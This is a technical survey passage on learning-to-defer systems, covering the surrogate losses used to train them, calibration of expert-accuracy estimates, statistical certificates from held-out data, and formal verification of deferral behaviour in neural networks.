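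The Mozannar–Sontag loss gives extra weight to cases that many experts get right, as in the earlier example of four identical experts. This happens because the outputs compete with each other, and Montreuil and colleagues prove that replacing the loss's logarithm with other common functions does not remove this competition.

PiCCE avoids the extra weight but can suppress a good expert. Suppose a generalist and a specialist are both right about a case, with outputs of 0.21 and 0.20. A training step pushes the generalist's score up with a force of 0.58 but pushes the specialist's score down with a force of 0.40. This widens the generalist's lead and makes the same outcome more likely next time, so a specialist may never get the cases for which they would be the better choice.

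The linear loss depends only on S, the total output on actions that would have been right. The combined gradient towards those actions is S · (1 − S), which is at most 0.25. If a badly wrong network has S = 0.01, the gradient is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy on a class with that output. The linear loss also has no term that favours the better of two experts who were both right on a case.

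The other two losses have the weaknesses described earlier. The asymmetric softmax links the class scores to errors about the experts, and the one-versus-all loss gives class outputs that may not add up to 1.

Montreuil and colleagues proposed the decoupled loss, described earlier, which scores the classes and each expert separately. It averages the experts' terms instead of adding them, so a larger pool of experts does not outweigh the classes. They built artificial problems to trigger each weakness. With 24 redundant experts, the error rate was above the best possible by 34.8 percentage points for the Mozannar–Sontag system, 23.8 for PiCCE and 0.02 for the decoupled system. In a test with a rare specialist, the decoupled system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time on cases where others were also right, and PiCCE never did. These tests show that the weaknesses can be severe, but not that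 they are common.

CIFAR-10 gives a better idea of their size on real images, though the experts were again simulated and redundant. The table shows the percentage of images that each system got right, and the percentage its classifier would have got right alone:

| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
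| No deferral | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| One-versus-all | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Mozannar–Sontag | 81.5 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| Linear | 70.3 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

All five earlier losses did worse than a classifier that never defers. With 32 experts, the Mozannar–Sontag classifier was still fairly good, but the system lost 16 points by misrouting images. The asymmetric softmax made the classifier itself worse. The linear loss left the classifier near chance, and its constant score of 70.3% suggests that it sent every image to an expert. The decoupled loss avoided these problems, but deferral improved on the plain classifier by only about 1 point.

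The differences almost disappeared with human answers. On CIFAR-10H, the decoupled system was right on 96.2% of images whether 5, 10 or 20 answers were available, and systems trained with the other losses were right on 94.6% to 96.0%. All were far more accurate than the classifier alone, which was right on 89%. Montreuil and colleagues froze the network and trained only its last layer, so the experts' terms in the loss could not degrade the features the network had already learned. That may be why every classifier except the one trained with the linear loss stayed close to 89%.

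Deferral did less well in a test on Covertype, a tabular dataset about forest land. The experts were five trained models, and choosing a correct one whenever there was one would have been 9.8 percentage points more accurate than using the best model alone. The decoupled system was right on 93.4% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But its own classifier would have been right on 94.1% without deferring, so deferral lowered the system's accuracy.

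Montreuil and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from the loss or from the network's design. Using Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they copied a panel of eight specialists two or four times and compared the decoupled and Mozannar–Sontag losses across several designs. The decoupled loss won all 36 comparisons. It still led by more than 2 points when the classes and the experts had separate networks, so shared features cannot fully explain its advantage. As the fees for consulting experts rose, the share of images the system classified itself increased from 77% to 94%, while its classifier's accuracy stayed at about 92%.

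With separate networks, the decoupled loss splits into two unrelated problems, and training the networks together or in turn gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. The split is convenient but loses the main advantage of joint training. In the second clinic, a linear model trained with the decoupled loss would misdiagnose every child, as would one trained with the one-versus-all loss. This weakness does not show in the image benchmarks because their networks are large enough.

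Losses also tend to do best in their designers' own tests. The asymmetric softmax was the best loss in the tests by Cao and colleagues, who designed it, and PiCCE was the best in its designers' tests, but both did poorly on Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 problem. The number of experts explains part of this difference, since Cao and colleagues tested a single expert and the weakness of their loss appears only with several. But designers also choose the datasets, experts and settings, and most of these results average only three to five training runs.

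### Measured calibration

Staff who see an estimate of how likely the expert is to be right need that estimate to be accurate. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group cases by the estimated chance that the expert is right, compare each group's average estimate with how often the expert was right, and average the gaps.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment where many estimates of the expert's accuracy exceeded 100%, Verma and Nalisnick capped them at 100% and measured a calibration error of 7.6% for the Mozannar–Sontag loss. Their own one-versus-all loss had an error of 3.0%. Reading the raw deferral output as the expert's accuracy gave an error above 30%.

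Cao and colleagues compared more losses. For CIFAR-100, they simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on the first 20 or 60 classes and guessed on the rest. For the other two datasets, they derived the expert's answers from records of human labelling. These are the calibration errors in per cent:

| Data | Mozannar–Sontag | One-versus-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
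| CIFAR-100, 60 classes | 18.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Hate speech | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-16H (noisy photographs) | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |

The Mozannar–Sontag loss has the largest error in every row, as expected from the theory, because its estimates are unbounded. The errors of the other two losses are closer to each other, and on noisy photographs even the best estimate was off by 8 points on average. A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are useful for deferral. A model that gave the expert's overall accuracy as its estimate for every image would have an error near zero but wouldn't help choose which images to defer.

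Cao and colleagues also measured error rates when the expert could not take every case the system would defer. With an expert who was 94% accurate on 60 of the 100 classes, the Mozannar–Sontag and asymmetric softmax systems had similar error rates, 18.7% and 19.3%, but the Mozannar–Sontag system deferred 60% of images and the asymmetric softmax system 15%. When each could defer only 10%, their error rates were 59.4% and 22.9%. Unrestricted accuracy alone would not reveal this difference, which would matter in a hospital whose doctors were too busy to take every deferred case.

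### The experts in these tests

A simulated expert's skill usually depends on the class of the image, so any network that can recognise the class can also predict how accurate the expert will be. Real experts may fail for reasons that are not in the image, such as a missing medical history, and those failures could be much harder for a rejector to predict. The human answers in CIFAR-10H do not fill this gap because they come from many workers. The person behind an "expert" can change from one image to the next, so the system cannot learn any individual's strengths and weaknesses.

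Almost all the experts' answers also exist before training starts, so deferral cannot change them. Mozannar and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of the problem by treating the human as a fixed predictor. In a clinic, a doctor who sees only the cases a machine passed on might take more care with them, or tire from a run of difficult ones. The choice of loss alone can considerably change how many cases the expert receives. On the noisy photographs, the Mozannar–Sontag system sent 74% of images to the expert and the asymmetric softmax system sent 61%, but the benchmark used the same expert answer for each image under both.

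## Certificates computed from held-out data

The bounds on surrogate losses depend on quantities that nobody can measure, such as the lowest loss any model could reach. Developers can instead test a finished system on labelled cases not used in training and compute a held-out certificate, which is a bound on the error rate that holds with a stated probability. The method works for any classifier, though a poor one may have to defer nearly every case.

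### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that a hospital has a classifier that gives each case a confidence score. The hospital wants to keep the cases above some threshold and send the rest to a doctor. It also wants to be 95% sure that the classifier is wrong on at most 5% of the kept cases. For a single threshold, chosen in advance, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect fresh cases with known labels from the same population as future cases.
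2. Count the cases that score above the threshold, n, and the classifier's mistakes on them, k.
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer mistakes in n cases would have a probability of exactly δ, here 5%.
4. Accept the threshold if b is no higher than the target.

The value b is called the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, and it solves:

P(Binomial(n, b) ≤ k) = δ

With 10 errors in 500 kept cases, the observed error rate is 2% and b is about 3.4%. If the true rate were higher than b, 10 or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The threshold therefore meets a 5% target but not a 3% one.

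A small sample cannot certify a strict error target, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on it. *ThinkJev* (2026), which applies the method to a language model's quick answers, gives the minimum number of kept cases as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the target error rate and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, this is 59 cases for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target.

The hospital would prefer the lowest threshold that passes, because it leaves the fewest cases for the doctor. But when it tries 20 thresholds, there are 20 chances that one passes only because the sample happened to contain few errors. The simplest correction divides δ by 20, which keeps the chance that any of the 20 bounds fails to at most 5%. For 10 errors in 500 cases, this raises the bound from 3.4% to 4.5%.

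No correction for multiple testing is needed if the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and testing stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *ThinkJev* and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) both use this approach. However, the strictest thresholds keep few cases, so an early failure can end the search too soon. *ThinkJev* therefore starts at the first threshold that keeps enough cases to pass if none of them is an error.

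Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead use binary search to find the threshold and divide δ by the number of steps. They used about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, a network with 93.5% accuracy and a δ of 0.1%. With a 1% error target, the network kept 78.6% of new images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. With a 5% target, it kept 96.0% and was wrong on 4.9% of those. Their proof has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while the search chooses it using the labels from earlier steps. Dividing δ among all the thresholds the search could reach would close the gap.

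Kotte shows that if a classifier's overall error rate μ is above the target α, the system must defer at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of cases, even if the classifier would have got every deferred case wrong. The first clinic's classifier is wrong on 16% of cases, so a 5% target requires deferring at least 11.6%. The clinic would have to defer 40%, because only type A's error rate meets the target. Kotte tested 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and target, and could certify only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the bound. In most of the tasks, the models' error rates were far above the targets.

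### Language models that state their confidence

When a language model is available only through an interface that returns text, its only confidence score is a number it writes beside its answer. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether these numbers can support certified deferral to a human. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing (1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA).

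Shen proved two limits on recalibration, which replaces stated confidences with more realistic ones. If recalibration preserves the order of the scores, thresholds can select the same sets of answers as before, so the error rate at each level of coverage doesn't change. A score of 0.9 may now mean 90% accuracy, but the scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The other limit applies to temperature scaling, a common method that divides the log-odds of every score by the same positive constant. Division cannot move a score from above 50% to below it, so if a model's confidence is always above 50% but its accuracy is lower than that, its calibration error will remain at least 50% minus its accuracy. The smallest Qwen model was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions, which implies an error of at least 27.6 points, and Shen measured 28.3. Platt scaling, which also adds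 a constant to the log-odds, reduced the error to 6.0 points.

The models' stated confidences contained little information about whether an answer was right. Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both datasets, regardless of the model's accuracy. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only 47% to 66% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

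For the certificates, Shen treated each distinct confidence value as a candidate threshold and divided a δ of 5% among them. With a target of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset received a certificate:

| Model | Dataset | Error rate on all questions | Coverage | Error rate on kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
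| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Deferral made a large difference only in the last row. In the first row, the certificate mostly confirms that the model is accurate enough to answer almost every case.

No combination passed at a target of 10%, largely because 200 questions are too few. With 20 candidate thresholds, about the average number in the study, a model that deferred none of the 200 questions could make at most 8 mistakes and still pass. Without correction for multiple thresholds, the limit would be 12 mistakes, or 6%, which is still below the best model's error rate. When a model fails, Shen's system defers every question to a human.

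A certificate also depends on the quality of the calibration data. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the correct option came first in every question, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options, which reduced that program's accuracy to 24.8%. Certificates don't carry over to other tasks. When thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge were used on TruthfulQA, the error rates of all five models tested exceeded 20%, by as much as 31 points.

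### Experts as the source of labels

Many organisations have no labelled data for the work they want to automate, but have experts who can judge it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, certify systems in which one AI component drafts an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first component tries again, and after a set number of failed attempts the task goes to a human. Developers have to choose the passing score and the number of attempts. Allowing more attempts releases more answers, but can raise or lower the error rate among the released answers.

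In a pilot phase, Cho and Sun give each task a randomly chosen passing score, and an expert judges the first answer that reaches it. They then run a binomial test on every combination of passing score and attempt limit. To correct for the number of tests, they use a version of Holm's method, which starts with the combination that has the strongest evidence. The method divides δ among the combinations that have not yet passed the test, so each success makes the remaining tests easier to pass.

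On questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit, the share of tasks released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts judged more answers, although the AI system did not change. The error rate among released answers was about 1.2%, so the certificate was conservative. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of tasks.

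### Conformal methods and exchangeability

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. Developers use held-out data to make the sets large enough to contain the true label in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses these sets to decide when a model is too uncertain to answer, and records of experts' past mistakes to decide which expert to ask. The method needs no trained rejector, but its coverage guarantee applies to the label sets, not the final answers.

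Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of loss. In the form given by *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, it picks the least strict threshold for which:

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Let the loss be 1 if the system keeps a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 500 calibration cases and a target of 2%, the threshold may allow at most nine such errors. This limits the share of all cases that the system keeps and gets wrong, which can be much lower than the error rate among kept cases.

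The theorem requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, but the error rate among kept cases can rise because a stricter threshold may remove mostly correct answers. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that, for such losses, the excess over the target is of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of thresholds and n is the number of held-out cases. With 100 thresholds and 500 cases, this square root is about 0.10, which is too large to be useful for a 2% target.

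Conformal risk control also bounds an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, so one hospital's threshold could allow twice the target rate if other samples would have given stricter thresholds. The binomial certificate instead limits how often a threshold allows more than the target rate.

Conformal guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering, so no one could tell which of the shuffled cases was new. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, and the binomial certificate requires that independence. A hospital would violate these assumptions by calibrating on unusually interesting cases, or by counting ten images of the same patient as ten separate cases. Even a properly drawn sample can stop being representative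 once the system is in use.

Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, replace the assumption of exchangeability with ongoing random checks. Their system labels cells on pathology slides, where the mix of cells changes as the pathologist moves across the tissue. An expert reviews a random 10% of every batch, and the system uses the results to adjust the label sets for later batches. Zhang and colleagues prove that the long-run error rate stays near or below the target however the cells change. In tests with a 10% target, the system labelled up to 70% of cells without expert review. But the error rate is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of all cells, including those the system did not label. If it labelled 70% of the cells, as many as 14% of its labels could be wrong without exceeding the target.

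### Including the expert's errors

Most of these certificates cover only the cases the machine keeps. If the first clinic sent its type C cases to the expert, who is right on half of them, a certificate for the kept cases would be no worse. To certify the whole system, the clinic would also need the expert's answers on the deferred calibration cases. It could then use the same binomial formula, counting mistakes by the classifier or the expert. If the clinic's best rule made 115 mistakes on 1,000 fresh cases, the 95% upper bound on the system's error rate would be 13.3%, which is below the error rates of the classifier alone (16%) and the expert alone (15.5%).

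Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, prove a similar bound for a system that assesses lung nodules, although its "expert" is a specialised neural network. Their bound adds √(log(1/δ) / (2n)) to the observed error rate. For 191 test cases, this term is 8.9 percentage points. The system was wrong on 13.1% of cases, so the certificate would be about 22%, compared with about 18% from the exact binomial bound. They chose the threshold using predictions on all the data, including the cases used for the certificate, so they did not strictly meet the theorem's requirement of a fixed threshold.

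Other whole-system guarantees assume that the expert is right. *Careful Judge* (2026) counts every escalated case as correct. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) treats the expert's answer as the true label. Its method labels a fixed collection of items so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the labels are wrong. Because the number of errors can only grow as the AI labels more items, the method can fail only if the bound fails at the first unsafe threshold. It therefore needs no correction for trying many thresholds.

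Candès and colleagues avoided 14% of expert labels when sorting news articles by political bias, and 60% on ImageNet. A simpler rule, which accepted GPT-4o's answer whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10%, avoided 63% of expert labels on headlines about global warming, but 10.1% of the resulting labels were wrong. Any mistakes the experts make are in addition to the certified 5%.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives a lower bound on accuracy that includes the experts' reliability. The bound is (1 − α) times the chance that the experts' combined answers favour the true label. For an α of 5% and a single expert whose answer favours the true label 85% of the time, the bound is about 81%. This is too low to show that the expert and model together beat the expert alone.

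### An average that can hide a group

In this setting, "certified" means that the average error rate is low with high probability. If 100 hospitals each ran the threshold procedure at 95% confidence, about five could exceed their target error rate, and none could tell from its own certificate. Even a hospital that met its target would have no guarantee for a particular patient, since all ten errors in the 500-case example could involve the same rare condition.

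Errors can concentrate in one group of cases even when a threshold is meant to limit the average error rate. During gallbladder removal, surgeons should have a clear view of certain structures before they place the first clip. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that analyzes the video and either confirms this view or prompts the surgeon to check again. A view counted as adequate if at least two of three experts rated it adequate. With a threshold meant to limit false confirmations to 10% on average, the software wrongly confirmed 8 (21%) of the 39 inadequate views that one expert had considered adequate.

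More accurate software would not necessarily solve this problem. Xiang and colleagues modelled each panel as a random sample from a larger pool of experts. They proved that, at a fixed average rate of false confirmations, the rule that confirms as many adequate views as possible also wrongly confirms the most disputed ones. They therefore require separate certificates for the disputed videos and for groups defined by equipment vendor and country. Each group needs at least 22 calibration videos for a 10% target at 90% confidence.

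The stricter rule wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos. With so few videos, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong confirmations was 15%, so the test could not show that the rate was below 10%. The rule also reduced the share of adequate views that the software confirmed in time from 35% to 10%.

### Proving calibration to outsiders

A dishonest organisation could use deferral as an excuse to treat some people worse. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lender that deliberately lowers its model's confidence for one group, so that those applicants face a slow or demanding review. The model's accuracy barely changes, so its confidence for that group falls well below its accuracy, and a calibration test can detect the gap. In their proposal, the lender commits to one model, runs it on an auditor's reference cases, and gives a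 zero-knowledge proof that confidence and accuracy differ by less than an agreed limit in every confidence band. This cryptographic method proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, so the model stays secret. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for a small loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds for a large image network. The reference cases must include enough people from the targeted group, and an honest but badly calibrated model would also fail the test.

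## Formal proofs about every input in a region

A held-out certificate bounds a system's error rate, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how the system will treat the next patient. Formal verification can answer some questions about individual patients. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precisely stated property, called a specification, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a chosen region. It uses the network's weights rather than test cases, so a proof also covers inputs that nobody has recorded.

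For example, a hospital that trained its system almost entirely on adults might want it to defer every infant's case to a doctor. If the system deferred all 1,000 infants' cases in a test, the hospital could be fairly sure that it rarely fails to defer one. A proof would establish that the system defers the case of every infant whose measurements fall within the ranges the proof covers.

### What the verifier has to prove

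A system like Mozannar and Sontag's defers when its deferral score, g_d, is higher than all its class scores, g_1 to g_K. To prove that it defers on every input in a region S, the verifier must show that:

g_d(x) − g_i(x) > 0 for every x in S and every class i

Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the verifier can work with the scores directly. The region is usually a box, which sets a range for each input, such as an age of 0 to 2 years and a pulse of 80 to 200. The box can also be a small one around a single image, in which each pixel may change by up to ε.

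The verifier can find the lowest value of g_d − g_i in the box separately for each class i. If all K minimums are positive, the system defers throughout the box. Each minimum is easy to find for linear models, because it occurs at a corner of the box and the signs of the weights determine which corner. For networks with hidden layers, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard.

### Bounding the output of a small network

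Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. This avoids the search for an exact minimum. The ranges may be wider than necessary, but if the final one is narrow enough, the property holds.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

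output = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU, the most common function between the layers of such networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the output is the system's only class score and the deferral score is always 2.4, so the system defers whenever the output is below 2.4. The output never exceeds 2, which it reaches when x1 = 1, so the system defers on every input. The verifier has to prove this without knowing that the maximum is 2.

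The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 3, but this bound is too high for the proof. It is loose because the output could reach 3 only if x2 were 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second.

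Zonotopes keep track of such connections. They write every value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Here x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2, which gives:

x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2

x1 − x2 = 0.5e1 − 0.5e2

The sum is never negative, so ReLU does not affect it. The difference can have either sign, which makes the second neuron unstable. A zonotope cannot follow the bend in ReLU at zero, so the verifier encloses the function in a band between two parallel lines. If z is the neuron's input and ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest band runs from z/2 to z/2 + 1/2. A new variable, e3, covers the width of the band, and the output becomes:

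output = 1.25 + 0.75e1 + 0.25e2 + 0.25e3

The highest possible value is 1.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. (Athavale and colleagues use a band twice as wide, which gives 3.) The bound of 2.5 is still above 2.4, so the proof fails even though the system defers on every input.

### Splitting the region

The verifier can now cut the box in two at x1 = 0.5 and bound each half separately. The unstable neuron has a narrower range in each half, so its band is tighter:

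| Range of x1 | Range of z = x1 − x2 | Upper edge of the band | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | (z + 1) / 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 | (z + 1) / 3 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | (2z + 1) / 3 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 |

Both halves have bounds below 2.4 and together they cover the whole box, so the system defers on every input in it. The best place to split depends on the method. The interval bound on the right half would still be 3, but cutting x2 into three equal parts would lower every interval bound to 7/3.

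*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes how the verifier VERAPAK automates this process. VERAPAK keeps a queue of boxes whose status is unknown, starting with only the original region. It takes one box at a time and looks for a counterexample, tries to prove the box safe, or splits it into smaller boxes. It stops when the queue is empty or time runs out. The paper proves that the splitting step always finishes and is correct, which matters because losing part of the region in a split would invalidate the proof.

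A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. Bound propagation is sound because its ranges always contain the true values. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Bound propagation alone is incomplete, as the failure at 2.5 shows.

Splitting the inputs does not always make a verifier complete. Suppose the specification were that the output is at most 2, which is true. Any box that includes the corner x1 = x2 = 1, however small, has a zonotope bound slightly above 2, so the verifier would keep splitting forever. It can avoid this by splitting on the sign of the unstable neuron instead. If x1 − x2 is positive, the output is 2 · x1, and otherwise it is x1 + x2. Neither can exceed 2, which completes the proof. But a network with N unstable neurons may need up to 2^N such cases, so a complete verifier can still take too long to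 be useful.

### The scale of current verifiers

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with splitting, won. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

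The smallest networks in the competition have a few hundred parameters. The largest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and takes about 150,000 input values. Tools had an average of 20 minutes for each of its 18 problems, compared with about 100 seconds per problem for image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Problems with large image networks usually concern slight changes to a single image, so a proof covers infinitely many inputs that all look nearly the same.

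Not every tool in the competition is sound. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports success if the range between them contains no violation. Because the true range may be wider, its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. For large networks, the NNV tool can switch to conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee like those in the previous section.

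Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in theory might fail on a real computer. The organisers accept a counterexample as a disproof only if it breaks the specification, with no tolerance, when they run the network in a fixed software environment. If it comes within 0.0001 of doing so, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property. In the small example, the proof has a margin of about 0.07, far larger than any likely rounding error.

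### Proofs for networks that can abstain

Researchers have verified networks with an extra output for abstaining, which is the same layout as the Mozannar–Sontag model. Their aim was to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, train a network either to classify an altered image correctly or to abstain. If g_y is the score for the true label and g_a the score for abstaining, they require that:

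max(g_y(x), g_a(x)) ≥ g_k(x) for every altered version x and every wrong class k

This is a weaker property than deferral throughout a region, because the network may classify some altered versions and abstain on others. It is also harder to check, because neither score has to be the highest everywhere. Baharlouei and colleagues use the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average. The verifier therefore needs to find only one set of weights for which the average lead over class k is never negative in the box.

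For example, suppose t measures how much the image has changed, from 0 to 1. The true label's score exceeds the wrong class's score by 1 − 2t, and the abstain score exceeds it by 2t − 0.5. Each difference is negative for some values of t, but their average is always 0.25, so at least one of the two scores is always higher than the wrong class's score.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 photographs, in per cent. An image lacks a proof if the verifier could not show that every altered version is either classified correctly or rejected:

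| Largest pixel change | Network and verifier | Wrong on unaltered images | Images without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | No abstain class, interval bounds | 50.5 | 68.4 |
| 8/255 | One abstain class, interval bounds | 55.6 | 63.6 |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes, interval bounds | 56.7 | 61.5 |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes, β-CROWN | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| 16/255 | No abstain class, interval bounds | 69.0 | 78.1 |
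| 16/255 | One abstain class, interval bounds | 66.4 | 67.9 |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes, interval bounds | 66.3 | 64.6 |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes, β-CROWN | 66.3 | 62.8 |

β-CROWN splits on the signs of neurons and has tighter bounds than interval propagation. At a pixel change of 8/255, it found proofs for another 3.9% of images without any change to the network. Those images had been safe all along, but interval bounds were too loose to prove it.

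At 16/255, the last network lacks a proof for 62.8% of images but is wrong on 66.3% of unaltered ones, because abstaining counts as a mistake on an unaltered image but as a success in the proof. A network that abstained on everything would have a proof for every image, so the share of images with a proof means little without the system's coverage. Making these networks provable also lowers their accuracy. They are wrong on more than half of unaltered photographs, compared with less than 10% for even the deliberately weak classifier in Mozannar and Sontag's tests.

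Several abstain classes work better than one because altered images can differ from real ones in several ways, and a single score may not detect all of these differences. An extra layer could merge the classes into one and give an equivalent network, but interval bounds become looser with each layer. In a small test with 400 points, the extra layer raised the number of points without a proof from 13 to 21.

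### Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs

A system that defers when its confidence is low should also defer on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Networks can be very confident about such inputs, however. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, tried to prove that a network stays unsure about an unfamiliar image even after someone alters it slightly. Their specification sets a maximum confidence p_max and requires that:

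confidence in label i ≤ p_max for every label i and every change of at most ε per pixel

If a system defers whenever its highest confidence is at most p_max, this would prove that it defers on the image and all the altered versions. Berrada and colleagues worked with networks with some randomness, such as ones that switch off random neurons on each run, so "confidence" here is an average over runs.

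They measured success by the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. To calculate a guaranteed minimum for this chance, they replaced the confidence on each unfamiliar image with the highest value their bounds allowed. For a small, 256-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits, the guaranteed minimum was 65% when each pixel could change by 0.01 and 36% when it could change by 0.05.

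The largest network that Berrada and colleagues tested had 11.8 million neurons, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones. Its guaranteed figure was 29.5% for changes of 0.001, compared with 0% from simpler bound propagation. This is a large improvement, but it is still below the 50% that random confidence scores would reach. The attacks they tried lowered the figure only to 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. Verification typically took about seven minutes per image.

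Each of these proofs also starts from a particular image. Nobody can describe "everything unfamiliar" as a set of boxes, so the hospital could prove that its system defers on the odd images it has collected and on slight variations of them, but it could not prove the same for every odd image that might arrive later.

### Comparing every pair of similar cases

Global robustness requires a classifier to assign the same class to any two inputs that differ by at most ε, so there is no need to choose a starting image. No useful classifier meets this requirement, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still lie on opposite sides of the border between classes.

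Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, made the property achievable by applying it only to confident predictions. Let conf(x) be the highest softmax output, and let x and x′ be any two inputs in the region. They require that:

if |x − x′| ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Borders between classes usually lie where confidence is low, so a good network can satisfy this property if the threshold τ is high enough. To verify the property, Athavale and colleagues combine two copies of the network into one that takes both inputs, then check it with an existing verifier, Marabou.

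Marabou cannot handle softmax, so the proof uses an approximation made of straight-line segments. The approximation gets worse as the number of classes grows. With five classes, it can understate the confidence by up to 0.34. To prove the property for confidences above 0.9, Marabou must therefore prove it for approximate confidences above 0.56, which is much harder.

The tests used networks with up to 50 neurons on four tables of personal data. For a network that rates credit risk, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. For the other three, it found proofs at every threshold above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

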